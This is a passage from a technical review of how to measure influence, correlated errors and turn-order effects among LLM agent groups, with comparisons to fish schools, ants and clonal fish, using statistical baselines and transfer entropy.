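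The researchers used that variant to compare two versions of their rule. Each version predicted whole runs on political statements from the opening opinions. The version built for random update times was right 80% of the time, and the version built for synchronous rounds was right 66% of the time. But assuming that nobody ever changes sides was right 78% of the time. That assumption is hard to beat because about 61% of the agents do not reconsider in any one round.

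According to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), the same model can produce different outcomes under parallel and sequential updating. In large groups, updating one randomly chosen member at a time approximates continuous time. This is closer to how a school of fish moves, since no signal makes all the fish turn at once. Repeating the run with random, one-at-a-time updates is therefore useful before comparing an agent group with a school. If a pattern disappears, it probably came from the original schedule.

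### Speaking first and leading

A sequential schedule can make an agent look like a leader. When one fish changes direction and others do the same a moment later, the first fish may be leading them. In a debate with a fixed speaking order, however, the same agent always answers first. If three identical agents each repeat the last answer they heard, the group will always adopt the first speaker's answer, and reversing the order will make a different agent look like the leader.

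In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) measured how far real models show this effect. In each debate, two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, then decided by majority. The study covered ten combinations of models and about 800 multiple-choice questions. In cases where the two sides had given different answers when asked alone and the group later adopted one of them, the group chose the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Group accuracy was 68.8% with the stronger model first and 66.4% with it last.

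The stronger model looks dominant in one speaking order and only slightly ahead in the other. Averaging the two gives 69%, a fairer estimate of its influence. Changing the order shifted its share by 21 percentage points, more than twice the 9.6 points it gained from being told to be less agreeable when it spoke last. But comparing the two orders does not isolate the advantage of speaking first. When the stronger model speaks last, it has just read two answers from copies of the same model, which may agree with each other, so it may also face a majority.

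The turn schedule can make the same model look stubborn or easily swayed. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had pairs of models judge 1,000 everyday moral dilemmas from Reddit. When both models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its opening verdict in 3.1% of dilemmas against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Claude changed its verdict in 28.2%. When Claude answered first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement in the first round, which suggests that GPT-4.1 was following Claude. In the opposite order, 40% of debates ended in agreement in the first round.

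When the models answered independently, they agreed in 66% of dilemmas. GPT-4.1 agreed more often than that after reading Claude's verdict, but Claude agreed less often after reading GPT-4.1's. The fitted model gives Claude almost no tendency to conform within a round, which would explain a figure near 66% but not one of 40%. Claude may have reacted against the other verdict, or to differences between the prompts for the two formats. These models are now old, so the method is of more lasting interest than the figures.

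The effects of speaking order do not always last. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six orders of a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent. The first speaker shifted everyone's attitudes early on, but attitudes in the closing remarks tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened. In the scheduling negotiations of *CalBench* (2026), the first speaker often set the starting point by proposing times. First speakers also gave away more private information than later ones (4.71 against 3.78 on the benchmark's measure), with little effect on the quality of their schedules.

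Designers have two common remedies for turn-order effects. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) lists random turn-taking, and *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) describes a format in which all agents write before any of them reads. Even when agents write at the same time, their messages must appear in some order in the prompt. Saab and Abdallah gave single agents a history in which two records showed one label and one record showed another. When the odd record came last, Qwen2.5-14B ranked the minority label highest in 91.6% of tests, compared with 25.0% for Qwen2.5-32B. So an agent can gain influence by speaking first in a debate or by appearing last in a prompt. A test for leadership should shuffle both the speaking order and the order of messages in the prompt, and count only the influence that remains.

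### Rounds, calls and hours

If all agents write at once, influence can travel one link per round. *Think-Before-Speak* (2026) counts one speaking interval per agent in each round when agents take turns. In a group of 32, the last speaker may then be reacting to a chain of 31 messages from the same round. A delay of "one round" means different things in the two formats, so lagged correlations from them are not comparable.

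Timestamps can also make one agent appear to influence another when it did not. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), the program calls one agent, holds back its message, calls the other and then shows both messages. The second agent writes its message without having read the first, so anyone who inferred influence from the call times would wrongly find a leader in every round.

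Some agents may also receive no new information in a round. In Saab and Abdallah's runs where agents kept a record of earlier rounds, the similarity rule left at least one agent unpaired for an average of 132.7 consecutive rounds out of 200. A delay measured in rounds means very little for that agent, so it would be better to count the messages an agent has read since an event.

Clock time matters when agents work without rounds. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours for tasks such as writing fast code for graphics chips, and let them post to a shared forum at any time. An hour is then the same for every agent. But the delay between one agent's post and another's reply depends partly on server speed and on how long the second agent took to finish what it was doing, so it is not a reaction time in the biological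 sense.

### Agents that choose partners and roles

In these forum teams, the network resulted largely from the agents' behavior. Wang and colleagues assigned no roles or work, and any agent could read any note, so no one could have predicted from the links alone who would copy whom. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. On one task, after an agent began announcing its experiments before running them, 88% of its teammates started doing the same. The software still set limits, since in teams of 64 and 100 the forum's index listed only the newest posts and those an agent had not yet read.

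Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar experiment by the AI company, in which 45 agents with identical prompts searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, using a shared forum. The agents built their own tools and learned to specialize in particular kinds of search. The report doesn't measure the specialization, so readers can't tell how much it exceeds the differences that would arise by chance among 45 agents working separately.

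In a second experiment, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents write a computer game for 12 hours and measured code sharing, the proportion of an agent's files that others had written. Each file is weighted by the share the agent wrote itself, so an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 had both a high acceptance rate and relatively high sharing. The program allowed all of them to collaborate, but how much they did depended on the model.

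The roles a prompt gives agents can differ from the roles they actually play. Some of Anthropic's prompts named specialist teams or made one agent the CEO, but this made little difference. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager who assigned all the work, results got worse on all three tasks they report. On one, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the average of 76.5 for teams with a forum. The manager's workers could not read each other's findings, whereas Anthropic's agents kept their forum. The two studies also used different tasks and models, but losing the links between workers may have mattered more than the hierarchy.

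When agents choose whom to write to, the number of messages each one receives is informative, but it should be compared with a null model in which recipients are chosen at random. *Silo-Bench* (2026) defines an emergent leader as any agent that receives more than 1.5 times the group's average number of messages. If ten agents each sent ten messages to random recipients, at least one would meet this definition in about a third of runs. Emergent leaders did not consistently improve results in the benchmark, perhaps partly because some met the definition only by chance.

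On open platforms, interactions depend on both the platform's design and the agents' choices. Agents on Moltbook choose which posts to answer, so the reply network is a finding about their behavior. But the platform also gives them a checklist that shapes what they do.

### Animals with restricted contacts

Some animal networks are also partly fixed in advance. Mersch and colleagues kept their ant colonies in a nest and a separate foraging chamber, which limited where workers could meet. Ants in the wild also meet along trails, but they lay the trails themselves and so shape that part of the network.

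Experimenters can control contacts more directly. They have held two subgroups of fish at chosen distances from each other, and played the same calls to bats in separate chambers. This resembles setting entries of a link matrix to zero. Where contact is still possible, biologists have to measure whether the animals respond, because two fish that can see each other may not. Two agents may also fail to respond to each other's messages when those messages reach their prompts, so their responses have to be measured too.

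## Correlated outputs from copies of one model

Agents can agree even if none of them has responded to another. When two copies of one model give the same answer, a message from one may have changed the other's answer. The prompt they both received may also have led them to it, or their shared weights may make it likely however the prompt is worded. This problem is milder in animal studies, because a common cause such as a shadow over a fish tank soon passes, while copies of a model share their weights in every round of every run.

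### Agreement without contact

Suppose two copies answer the same question without exchanging messages, and each picks among three options with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. They agree with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66, or 66% of the time. Two agents that picked uniformly would agree 33% of the time. Anyone who used 33% as the baseline would wrongly attribute about half of the agreement to interaction.

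The net opinion has the same weakness, since it averages 0.8 without any contact if each copy says "yes" 90% of the time.

Rewording the question and shuffling the options with the same model shows how much of the agreement between copies depends on the exact prompt. Giving the original prompt to a different model shows how much depends on the weights. The two effects aren't additive, because a prompt acts only through the weights, and the same wording can push two models towards opposite answers.

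Outputs from different models are not fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong option. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen uniformly at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

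Part of this agreement probably comes from the questions. If one wrong option on each question attracts 75% of the errors and the other two split the rest equally, independent models will agree on 59% of the questions they both get wrong. Uniform choice among the wrong options is therefore too low a baseline here as well, and the 60% overstates the similarity between models that isn't due to the questions. In a vote, though, a popular wrong option still leads models to make the same errors, so replacing a copy with another company's model doesn't guarantee an independent vote.

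### Variation between runs

Variation in net opinion between runs can often distinguish copies that don't communicate from agents that persuade each other, but the average net opinion can't. A vote coded as +1 or −1 with an average of 0.8 has a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If N copies vote independently on one fixed prompt, the variance of their net opinion between runs is 0.36/N, so multiplying it by N gives 0.36 for any group size.

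If 32 agents talk until they are unanimous and "yes" wins in 90% of runs, the net opinion still averages 0.8, but N times its variance is 32 × 0.36 ≈ 11.5. An excess over 0.36, the value for independent agents with the same mean, is therefore much better evidence than a high mean that the agents influenced one another.

An excess still does not prove interaction, because anything that differs between runs but is the same for all agents within a run also produces one. Suppose half the runs use a wording that makes each copy say "yes" 90% of the time, and the other half use a wording that makes it 70%. For 32 agents that exchange no messages, N times the variance is then 1.88. Model updates between runs, web searches that return different pages on different days, and pooling several questions would have a similar effect.

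In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked teams of copies of one model for rough numerical estimates of quantities that are hard to know exactly. Some runs used an older version of the prompt. The errors of teammates who had never communicated correlated at up to 0.65 when measured relative to each question's average error across runs. The correlations were between −0.010 and 0.032 when errors were measured relative to the question's average within the same run.

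Fixed differences between agents lower the baseline. If half the agents always say "yes" because of their personas and the other half say it 80% of the time, the net opinion averages 0.8. When the agents answer independently, N times its variance is 0.32, compared with 0.36 if every agent said "yes" 90% of the time. The baseline should therefore be the average of the agents' individual variances, which requires asking each agent the same question several times in isolation from the others.

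### The effective number of agents

Correlated agents contain less information than their number suggests. If the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the average of N agents varies as much as the average of

N_eff = N / (1 + ρ(N − 1))

independent agents. Ten agents with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. Adding more agents helps very little, since N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

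The correlation ρ depends on what varies in the data. When copies that don't communicate answer one fixed prompt, ρ is zero, and a hundred copies give a hundred independent samples of the model's answers. The answer the model tends to give may still be wrong. Across many questions, the copies' errors are correlated because the copies get the same questions wrong. Testing for interaction requires answers to one fixed prompt, while judging how far to trust a group's answer requires answers to many questions.

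Fortuna and Bertalanič measured how errors correlate, both for a given question and across questions, using 15 open-weight models and 2.5 million answers. For a given question and run, the errors of teammates were uncorrelated. Across questions, the errors of two copies of the same model correlated at 0.906, so 30 copies were equivalent to 1.1 independent agents. Averaging 30 answers reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single agent. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the answers to each question had also been right on average. The errors of two different models correlated at 0.591, so 30 different models with this correlation would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent agents.

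Some of the teams then debated for three rounds. The spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the error that teammates shared changed by less than 1%. These groups became highly ordered by any measure of agreement but hardly more accurate. The models had only 3 to 72 billion parameters, so larger ones may gain more from debate.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, distinguishes an error in the shared input from an error that copies make in reading it. In his experiment, a small language model read invented memos about a company's revenue. Each memo's figures differed somewhat from the true revenue, and the model had to do some arithmetic to get a total. If σ² is the variance of the memo's error, ν² the variance of the reading error and γ the correlation between two readings of the same memo, then two reports on one memo correlate at

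ρ = (σ² + γν²) / (σ² + ν²).

Bara estimated σ² at 2,519, ν² at 5,108 and γ at 0.719, which gives ρ = 0.81. With the measured correlation, 32 reports on one memo are equivalent to 1.2 independent reports, compared with 2.8 if the readings had independent errors.

Ignoring this correlation makes a system badly overconfident. When Bara combined reports as if they were independent, the 95% interval for revenue contained the true value in 94% of cases with one report, but in 26% with 32 reports on the same memo. With 16 reports on 16 different memos, it did so in 93% of cases, so the problem was the shared memo and not the number of reports. The last result also suggests that the model's reading errors depended on the memo, because an error in the same direction on every memo would not have averaged out.

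A reader cannot tell from the reports alone whether they are independent. If two sources are each right 70% of the time and both say "yes", the probability that "yes" is correct is 0.845 if the sources are independent and 0.70 if one copied the other. The reports are identical in both cases. Bara also tested software that groups reports by how similar their explanations are. Rewriting the explanations in a different vocabulary changed the number of groups it found by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the number of memos changed it by 0.04. A message log that records what each agent read is more useful for judging independence than any analysis of the agents' style.

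### Copies that misread the same teammate

Bara's experiment used only one model, so it can't show whether the readings shared errors because some memos were hard or because of something particular to that model's weights. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, compared several language models on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and depend on hints. The models read the opening rounds of 250 games and tried to infer which of two conventions for what a hint means each player was secretly following.

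In a four-player game, three players observe each teammate. The table shows how often copies of a model misread a teammate who had received a hint. That hint was the only evidence of the teammate's convention.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy wrong | 32% | 11% |
| All three copies wrong | 16% | 9% |
| All three wrong, if independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |
| Equivalent independent observers | 1.64 | 1.11 |

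The last row defines the effective number differently than above, as the number of independent copies that would all be wrong as often as the actual copies are. If one copy is wrong with probability q, then n independent copies are all wrong with probability qⁿ, so n is the logarithm of the probability that all copies are wrong divided by the logarithm of q. By this definition, each copy of the more accurate model adds less protection against a joint error, because the errors that model no longer makes are mostly scattered ones, while the errors that all copies make remain.

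Beaumaster and Schrater also estimated how often three copies of a model would fail together if only the difficulty of each teammate and the accuracy of the model mattered. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 failed together about as often as predicted, but three copies of Opus 5.5 did so 1.66 times as often as predicted. Hard cases in the shared record therefore account for the weaker models' joint errors, while shared weights appear to add to those of the strongest model. Consistent with this, three observers running on different Claude models were all wrong 7.5% of the time, less often than three copies of Opus, even though the mixed observers were less accurate individually.

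Where the record contained no evidence, the copies used a shared default. Opus answered "A", the convention that the prompt listed first, for 89% of the teammates who had received no hint. When the researchers swapped the two conventions' definitions but kept the labels, the default mostly stayed with the label. Three agents could therefore agree on "A" because the prompt listed it first.

Shared errors can make a task more or less likely to fail, depending on how many agents must be wrong for it to fail. If two agents are each right 80% of the time and the task fails only when both are wrong, it fails in 4% of cases with independent errors and 20% when the errors coincide. If one wrong agent is enough, it fails in 36% of cases with independent errors and still 20% when they coincide.

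People also err together on hard cases. Three people labelling the same image were all wrong 39 times as often as they would have been if their errors had been independent. A forecasting tournament is a closer comparison to interacting copies. Forecasters with the same training shared no more errors than forecasters with different training, but teammates, who saw each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters on different teams. In people, then, a shared method seems to matter less than contact, though this evidence is weaker than an experiment's because the teams may not have been random. For copies of a model, the shared method is the whole set of weights, and it matters a great deal.

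### Neighbours borrowed from another run

In animal studies, a researcher can replace each fish's neighbours with fish from another trial, as Salahshour did, and expect most of the social signal to disappear. When the agents are copies of one model, a neighbour taken from another run has the same weights and has answered the same question, so its votes still correlate with those of the agents in the first run.

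This remaining correlation is useful because it estimates how much agreement there would be without contact between the two agents. If s_i and s_j are the votes of two agents in the same run, and s_j* is the vote of the agent in position j in another run on the same question, the excess is

corr(s_i, s_j) − corr(s_i, s_j*),

with both correlations taken over many questions. Suppose each copy says "yes" with a probability of 0.9 on half the questions and "no" with a probability of 0.9 on the other half. Borrowed neighbours then correlate at 0.8² = 0.64. If real neighbours correlate at 0.75, the excess is 0.11. A researcher who borrowed neighbours from a run on a different question would find a correlation of zero and attribute the whole 0.75 to interaction.

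The borrowed agent should therefore have the same question, prompt, persona, model version and round as the real one. Matching the round rules out shifting records in time, a method that works for fish. *Telling coordination from coincidence* (Couture, 2026) builds virtual schools by shifting each fish's track in time, so that the fish share a tank but are not responding to each other. Shifting an agent's votes by five rounds would mean comparing opening answers with answers given after a long discussion.

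Couture compares forecasts of a group's polarization from the group's real dynamics with forecasts from a "twin", a model of the same animals with all influence between them removed. In 17 recordings of fish schools, forecasts from the real dynamics had 54% to 91% less error than the twin's. In the virtual schools, the reduction was between −10% and 7%. But he proves that, for linear forecasts, an unrecorded common input can produce the same score as real influence. Telling the two apart requires a record of the input or an intervention.

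Couture reanalysed an experiment that removed visual contact between zebrafish by filming them under infrared light, which they cannot see. His measure fell from 2.3% to zero for pairs and from 8.9% to zero for groups of three. The equivalent for text agents is to delete the messages and run the same agents again.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) use such paired runs in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* to judge how far to trust a vote. When agents answered mathematics questions separately, the majority's accuracy was higher than its share of the vote, because wrong agents tended to give different answers. When agents passed answers along a chain on questions designed to attract common misconceptions, the majority's accuracy was lower than its share of the vote. An 80% majority can therefore deserve more or less trust depending on how it formed.

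Comparisons with silent runs and with borrowed neighbours measure different effects. A borrowed neighbour has also been through a discussion, but with other agents. If discussion leads every run to the same answer, borrowed neighbours agree as much as real ones, and the excess agreement is zero. A comparison with silent runs would still show the change.

### Conventions from training or from interaction

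A dispute about the naming game shows how hard it can be to tell whether a result comes from a model's weights or from interaction. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), copies of a model played the game in random pairs. Each player was given a history of its own recent games and picked a name from a list. Both players gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Whole groups came to use the same name, although no agent was told that a group existed.

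Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be reproducing their training data, in which coordination games are a standard subject. They showed the rules to 14 models and asked what the game resembled. Most recognized a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg add that after a success, the program cuts a player's list down to the matching name, which makes further agreement on that name likely whatever the model does.

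Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defend their original study. They asked the models whether the game involved one opponent or a population, and the models always answered one opponent. An agent that believed this and stuck to its first successful name would hinder agreement in the group, because different pairs succeed with different names. A memorized outcome also would not explain why a small committed minority could overturn an established name, or why groups running on Llama 3.1 70B sometimes abandoned a shared name without such a minority.

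Each side is right about a different claim. Training may well have taught the models to repeat what worked, so the experiment is poor evidence that they invented a strategy or that they form conventions as people do. Barrie and Törnberg note that economics students also play such games differently after studying them. But knowing the strategy is not enough for two copies that cannot communicate to work out which of several equivalent names to pick. If each group agrees on one name but different groups settle on different names, the choice must have depended on something in each group's history. Flint Ashery and colleagues report that groups did not always settle on the same name, which shared training alone cannot explain.

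Groups favoured some names over others even when single agents showed no preference. The test for single agents covers only their first choice, before they have any history. Flint and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the original one, later measured how four models choose between two words for each of the 1,365 possible memories of up to five games. An agent can be neutral with an empty memory and still lean one way after a mixed history. All copies share this lean, so it accumulates as they play. The bias is then a property of the weights that appears only through interaction, and there is no clear way to say how much of it comes from each.

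This mechanism can also reverse a preference. Single agents running on Llama preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". When choosing between "her" and "his", single agents had nearly the same tendency on all four models, yet groups running on Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and groups running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". A baseline from copies that don't communicate would have predicted none of these differences.

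These experiments also show a limit of the variance test. Individual GPT-4o agents had no preference between one pair of words, so without contact, N times the variance of their net opinion would be 1. The table shows how often simulated groups settled on the word that groups favour, and the variance this implies if every group is unanimous.

| Agents | Groups settling on the favoured word | N × variance of net opinion |
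|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 2.9 |
| 10 | 72.0% | 8.1 |
| 100 | 98.1% | 7.5 |
| Above a threshold size | 100% | 0 |

Above the threshold, interaction removes the variation between runs and moves the agents' net opinion from 0 to 1. Someone looking only for excess variation would conclude that the agents had ignored each other, but comparing their net opinion with that of silent agents reveals the effect. Researchers should therefore compare both the mean and the variance with silent runs. The threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

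### Thirty rounds of conversation or of writing

Zheng and colleagues tested whether conversation changes copies of a model in ways unrelated to the topic discussed. In each run, eight copies of Qwen3-122B received one of two private briefs on how to divide a budget. In some runs, the copies then talked in pairs for 30 rounds. Before and after, every copy answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. The researchers added up the absolute changes in each copy's five trait scores and called the total "drift".

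A third set of copies had the same briefs and made as many model calls as the copies that talked to each other, but each wrote only to itself. Average drift in the two scenarios was as follows.

| | Community grants | Workforce transition |
|---|---|---|
| Brief only | 0.762 | 0.713 |
| 30 rounds of writing alone | 1.450 | 1.425 |
| 30 rounds of conversation | 1.680 | 1.625 |

In the two scenarios, conversation raised drift by 0.917 and 0.912 compared with the brief alone, or about 0.18 points per trait. Writing alone raised it by 0.688 and 0.713. The differences between conversation and writing alone were 0.230 and 0.200, with p-values of 0.143 and 0.392. The intervals for these differences run from slightly below zero to about 0.5, so the partners may have contributed nothing or a substantial part of the drift.

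Sampling noise raises drift, because the measure counts changes in either direction, but it does not explain the gap between the conversing copies and those with only a brief. The copies with only a brief saw the same prompt both times and still drifted by more than 0.7. At a sampling temperature of zero, their drift disappeared and the gap grew to 1.227 and 1.094. So something in 30 rounds of text changes a copy's later answers. It is unclear whether that text has to come from another agent. The comparison with silent copies that had only a brief would have been misleading by itself, so a silent baseline for a long discussion needs silent agents that also write a lot.

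The paper's title refers to a loss of independence between copies, which drift does not measure. Independence depends on whether agents in the same run change in similar ways. In the four main sets of runs, the correlation of drift between agents in a run ranged from −0.079 to 0.129. At 0.129, eight agents would be equivalent to 4.2 independent ones. At −0.079, agents in the same run changed slightly less alike than agents from different runs. The direct evidence of dependence is therefore weaker than the evidence of drift.

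### The run as the unit of analysis

Zheng and colleagues nevertheless treat each run as a single observation, rightly. Agents that have read each other's messages share a history, so a chance event in round 2 can affect all their later answers. A small correlation measured over a few runs does not show that the true correlation is zero.

Treating agents rather than runs as independent observations can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose there are ten runs of 32 agents, and the outputs of agents in the same run correlate at 0.5. The 320 agents are then equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and a standard error based on 320 would be about four times too small. Averaging each run to one number and comparing the ten averages avoids this problem and doesn't require estimating the correlation.

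With few runs, an exact test is possible. In the community-grant scenario, Zheng and colleagues had eight runs with conversation and five with only a brief. There are 1,287 ways to divide 13 runs into sets of eight and five. Drift was higher in every run with conversation than in any run without it, and only one of the 1,287 divisions is that extreme, so p = 1/1,287 ≈ 0.0008. With three runs on each side, only 20 divisions are possible, and a two-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.10 however many agents each run contains.

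Sometimes even the run is too small a unit of analysis. The 9,600 groups in the main analysis by El and colleagues cover only 60 questions, so a claim about questions in general rests on 60 observations. For the same reason, Fortuna and Bertalanič calculate their error margins from 529 questions rather than 2.5 million answers. A claim about language models in general requires data from many models. Moltbook is a single run with millions of comments, because everyone on the platform can read everyone else. Its data can support a description of what happened there, but without a second Moltbook for comparison, they can't show what would have happened with different early posts.

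### Clones with individual differences

Biologists can also study groups of genetically identical animals, such as the Amazon molly, an all-female fish whose offspring are clones of their mother. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) isolated mollies in highly standardized tanks directly after birth. They expected the fish to behave alike but found substantial individual differences. Raising the fish with more social contact did not change the amount of variation.

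*Born This Way*, a later study that recorded 107 mollies every second for 12 hours a day over their first 28 days, reports that individuality begins before birth and persists when the fish are exposed to signs of predators. *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* also points to subtle processes before birth, and reports that behaviour continues to change throughout life. It proposes clonal fish as a null model for how much individuals can differ without genetic or environmental differences.

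Clonal raider ants show the same thing in groups. *Behavioural individuality determines infection risk in clonal ant colonies* gives the relatedness within a colony as 0.996, where 1 means genetically identical, and notes that even colonies of six ants have stable differences in who does what. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant*, found that workers also divide up defence, more so in larger colonies. They think the ants probably differ in how strong a threat must be before they respond. *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor* combined models with tracking of the same species and concluded that such thresholds do not fully explain how the ants divide labour.

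Identical genes are a much weaker common cause of behaviour than identical weights. Genes affect behaviour through the growth of a body, and small accidents during that growth leave lasting differences. Some clonal fish are consistently more active than others when filmed repeatedly in the same empty tank. Copies of a model do not develop separately after training, so although their answers to a repeated prompt vary, no copy is consistently different from the rest.

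Copies can develop stable differences once their histories diverge, as when agents on a shared forum specialize. These differences are in the text of each agent's context, so if the program gives agent 7's context to agent 12, agent 12 will continue as agent 7 would have. Swapping contexts is therefore a simple way to test where a difference in behaviour comes from, and it has no equivalent for mollies or ants.

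## Measuring influence between members

Swapping two agents' contexts shows where a difference between them comes from, but not how much one agent's messages changed another's answers. Researchers estimate this influence from finished logs, by testing whether one member's past behavior helps predict another's future behavior, or from experiments in which they alter a message and let the receiver answer again.

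### A coin that two agents see at different times

Transfer entropy is the standard measure of influence in finished logs. To measure the influence of member a on member b, it compares two predictions of b's next state, b′. The first, p(b′ | b, a), uses the current states of both members, and the second, p(b′ | b), uses only b's.

Suppose a program flips a fair coin every round and shows the result to agent A immediately and to agent B one round later. Each agent reports the last result it saw, and the agents exchange no messages. B's next report always equals A's current one, so it can be predicted with probability 1 from A's report but only ½ from B's own past. The transfer entropy from A to B is therefore one bit, the maximum for a two-valued state, even though A never affects B. The transfer entropy from B to A is zero, so the results look like one-way influence from A to B.

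The remedy is to condition on the coin. If c is the toss that A has just seen and B is about to see, the measure becomes

TE(a→b | c) = Σ p(b′, b, a, c) log₂ [ p(b′ | b, a, c) / p(b′ | b, c) ].

Since c already determines b′, both probabilities are 1 and the result is zero. A complete message log permits this correction because the coin is in both agents' prompts, but a field recording often doesn't permit it. For example, if a gust of wind reaches one bird before another, the tracks show the second bird turning after the first but don't record the wind.

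Conditioning can also hide a real influence. Suppose the program shows the coin only to A, and B learns the result from A's message. The reports are the same as before, so the transfer entropy is still one bit and still falls to zero given the coin, even though A's message is now B's only source. We can distinguish the two cases from the stored prompts, which show whether B received the coin result from the program or from A's message. If B received both, we can't tell from the prompts which one it used.

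### Eight transitions per agent

Each run in the logs of El and colleagues has only eight transitions, too few to estimate transfer entropy reliably. Two agents that flip independent coins have a true transfer entropy of zero, but estimates from eight transitions average about 0.2 bits, because chance patterns in a small sample look like prediction and the estimate can never be negative. Pooling the four repetitions of each set-up gives 32 transitions and lowers the bias to about 0.05 bits.

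The problem gets worse as the number of possible states grows. An opinion in these logs can take six values, so the formula would need probabilities for 6³ = 216 combinations instead of eight. Sorting messages into ten types would raise that to 1,000.

Transfer entropy also misses influence that keeps an agent on the same side. If an agent changes sides in 5% of rounds, knowing other agents' past behaviour can reduce the uncertainty about its next side by at most 0.29 bits. If it never changes sides, the transfer entropy to it is zero, even if its neighbours' messages are all that stops it from changing.

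Drift causes the opposite error, making influence look stronger than it is. Opinions in these groups harden over the rounds, so one agent's state helps to identify the round, and the round helps to predict any other agent's next state. Shuffling one agent's record in time removes the drift along with any influence, so the comparison can't separate the two. The title of *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refers to this problem. Replacing a neighbour's state with one from the same round of another run avoids it, because this removes the influence but keeps the drift.

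Another option is to assume a formula for the influence, which requires estimating far fewer numbers than a table of probabilities does. El and colleagues compared their fitted rule with a version without neighbour terms, which predicts each vote from only the persona and question. That version scored 45% to 61% on the next round, against 75% to 86% for the full rule. This comparison is less strict than transfer entropy because neither version includes the agent's own last vote. Agents never see their earlier votes, but the last vote would still be evidence of a leaning that the persona's embedding misses, and the neighbour terms may capture some of that leaning.

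### Scoring the wording

Sorting messages into types discards most of their content. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, avoid this by using a language model to supply the probabilities. Their semantic transfer entropy from speaker Y to speaker X is the average of

log₂ p(X's message | X's past, Y's past, the rest) − log₂ p(X's message | X's past, the rest).

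The model first processes the whole conversation and assigns a probability to each token of X's message. It then repeats this with a mask that stops those tokens from drawing on Y's recent messages but changes nothing else. If a token has a probability of 0.20 without the mask and 0.05 with it, Y's messages contributed two bits to that token. Adding up these contributions across X's message and dividing by its number of tokens gives an average in bits per token.

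In 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to charity, the measure averaged 1.70 bits per token from persuader to listener and 0.05 in the other direction. This doesn't mean that the persuaders changed many minds. If one agent asks "Should we fund the bridge?" and another answers "No, we should not fund the bridge", the question makes the answer much easier to predict without persuading the second agent. In the charity conversations, personal stories were associated with lower scores, but Goodall and colleagues point out that this isn't evidence of whether the stories worked.

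The same paper scored 3,000 artificial conversations between speakers with flexible or rigid styles of thinking. Flexible speakers had more effect on the other speaker's wording, at 0.52 bits per token compared with 0.46 for rigid speakers. GPT-5-nano wrote both sides of each conversation in a single call, so the scores measure dependence between passages of text, not between separate agents. The scores also depended on the scoring model. For flexible speakers addressing rigid ones, they were 0.51, 0.44 and 0.39 with three small models, though the same direction was stronger with all three.

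For agents with public weights, a researcher can reduce this dependence by scoring each message with the agent's own model and its full stored prompt. This also helps with the coin problem. Goodall and colleagues list the absence of hidden common influences among the conditions for a causal reading. If two agents have the same memo in their prompts but the scoring model does not, the first agent's message reveals part of the memo and so helps predict the second agent's message. Including the memo in the scoring model's context removes this advantage. Another limit is that the mask isolates only direct influence. If Y convinces X in round 2 and X repeats the argument in round 5, X's own past already contains the argument, so the measure attributes little of the round 5 message to Y.

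### Information that only a group carries

Transfer entropy deals with one source at a time, but several members may predict something together that none predicts alone. Suppose A and B each flip a coin, and the outcome is 1 if their results differ. Neither coin reveals anything about the outcome, yet the two together determine it. The pair carries one bit of synergy. Information decomposition divides what two sources X₁ and X₂ reveal about a target Y into four parts:

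I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

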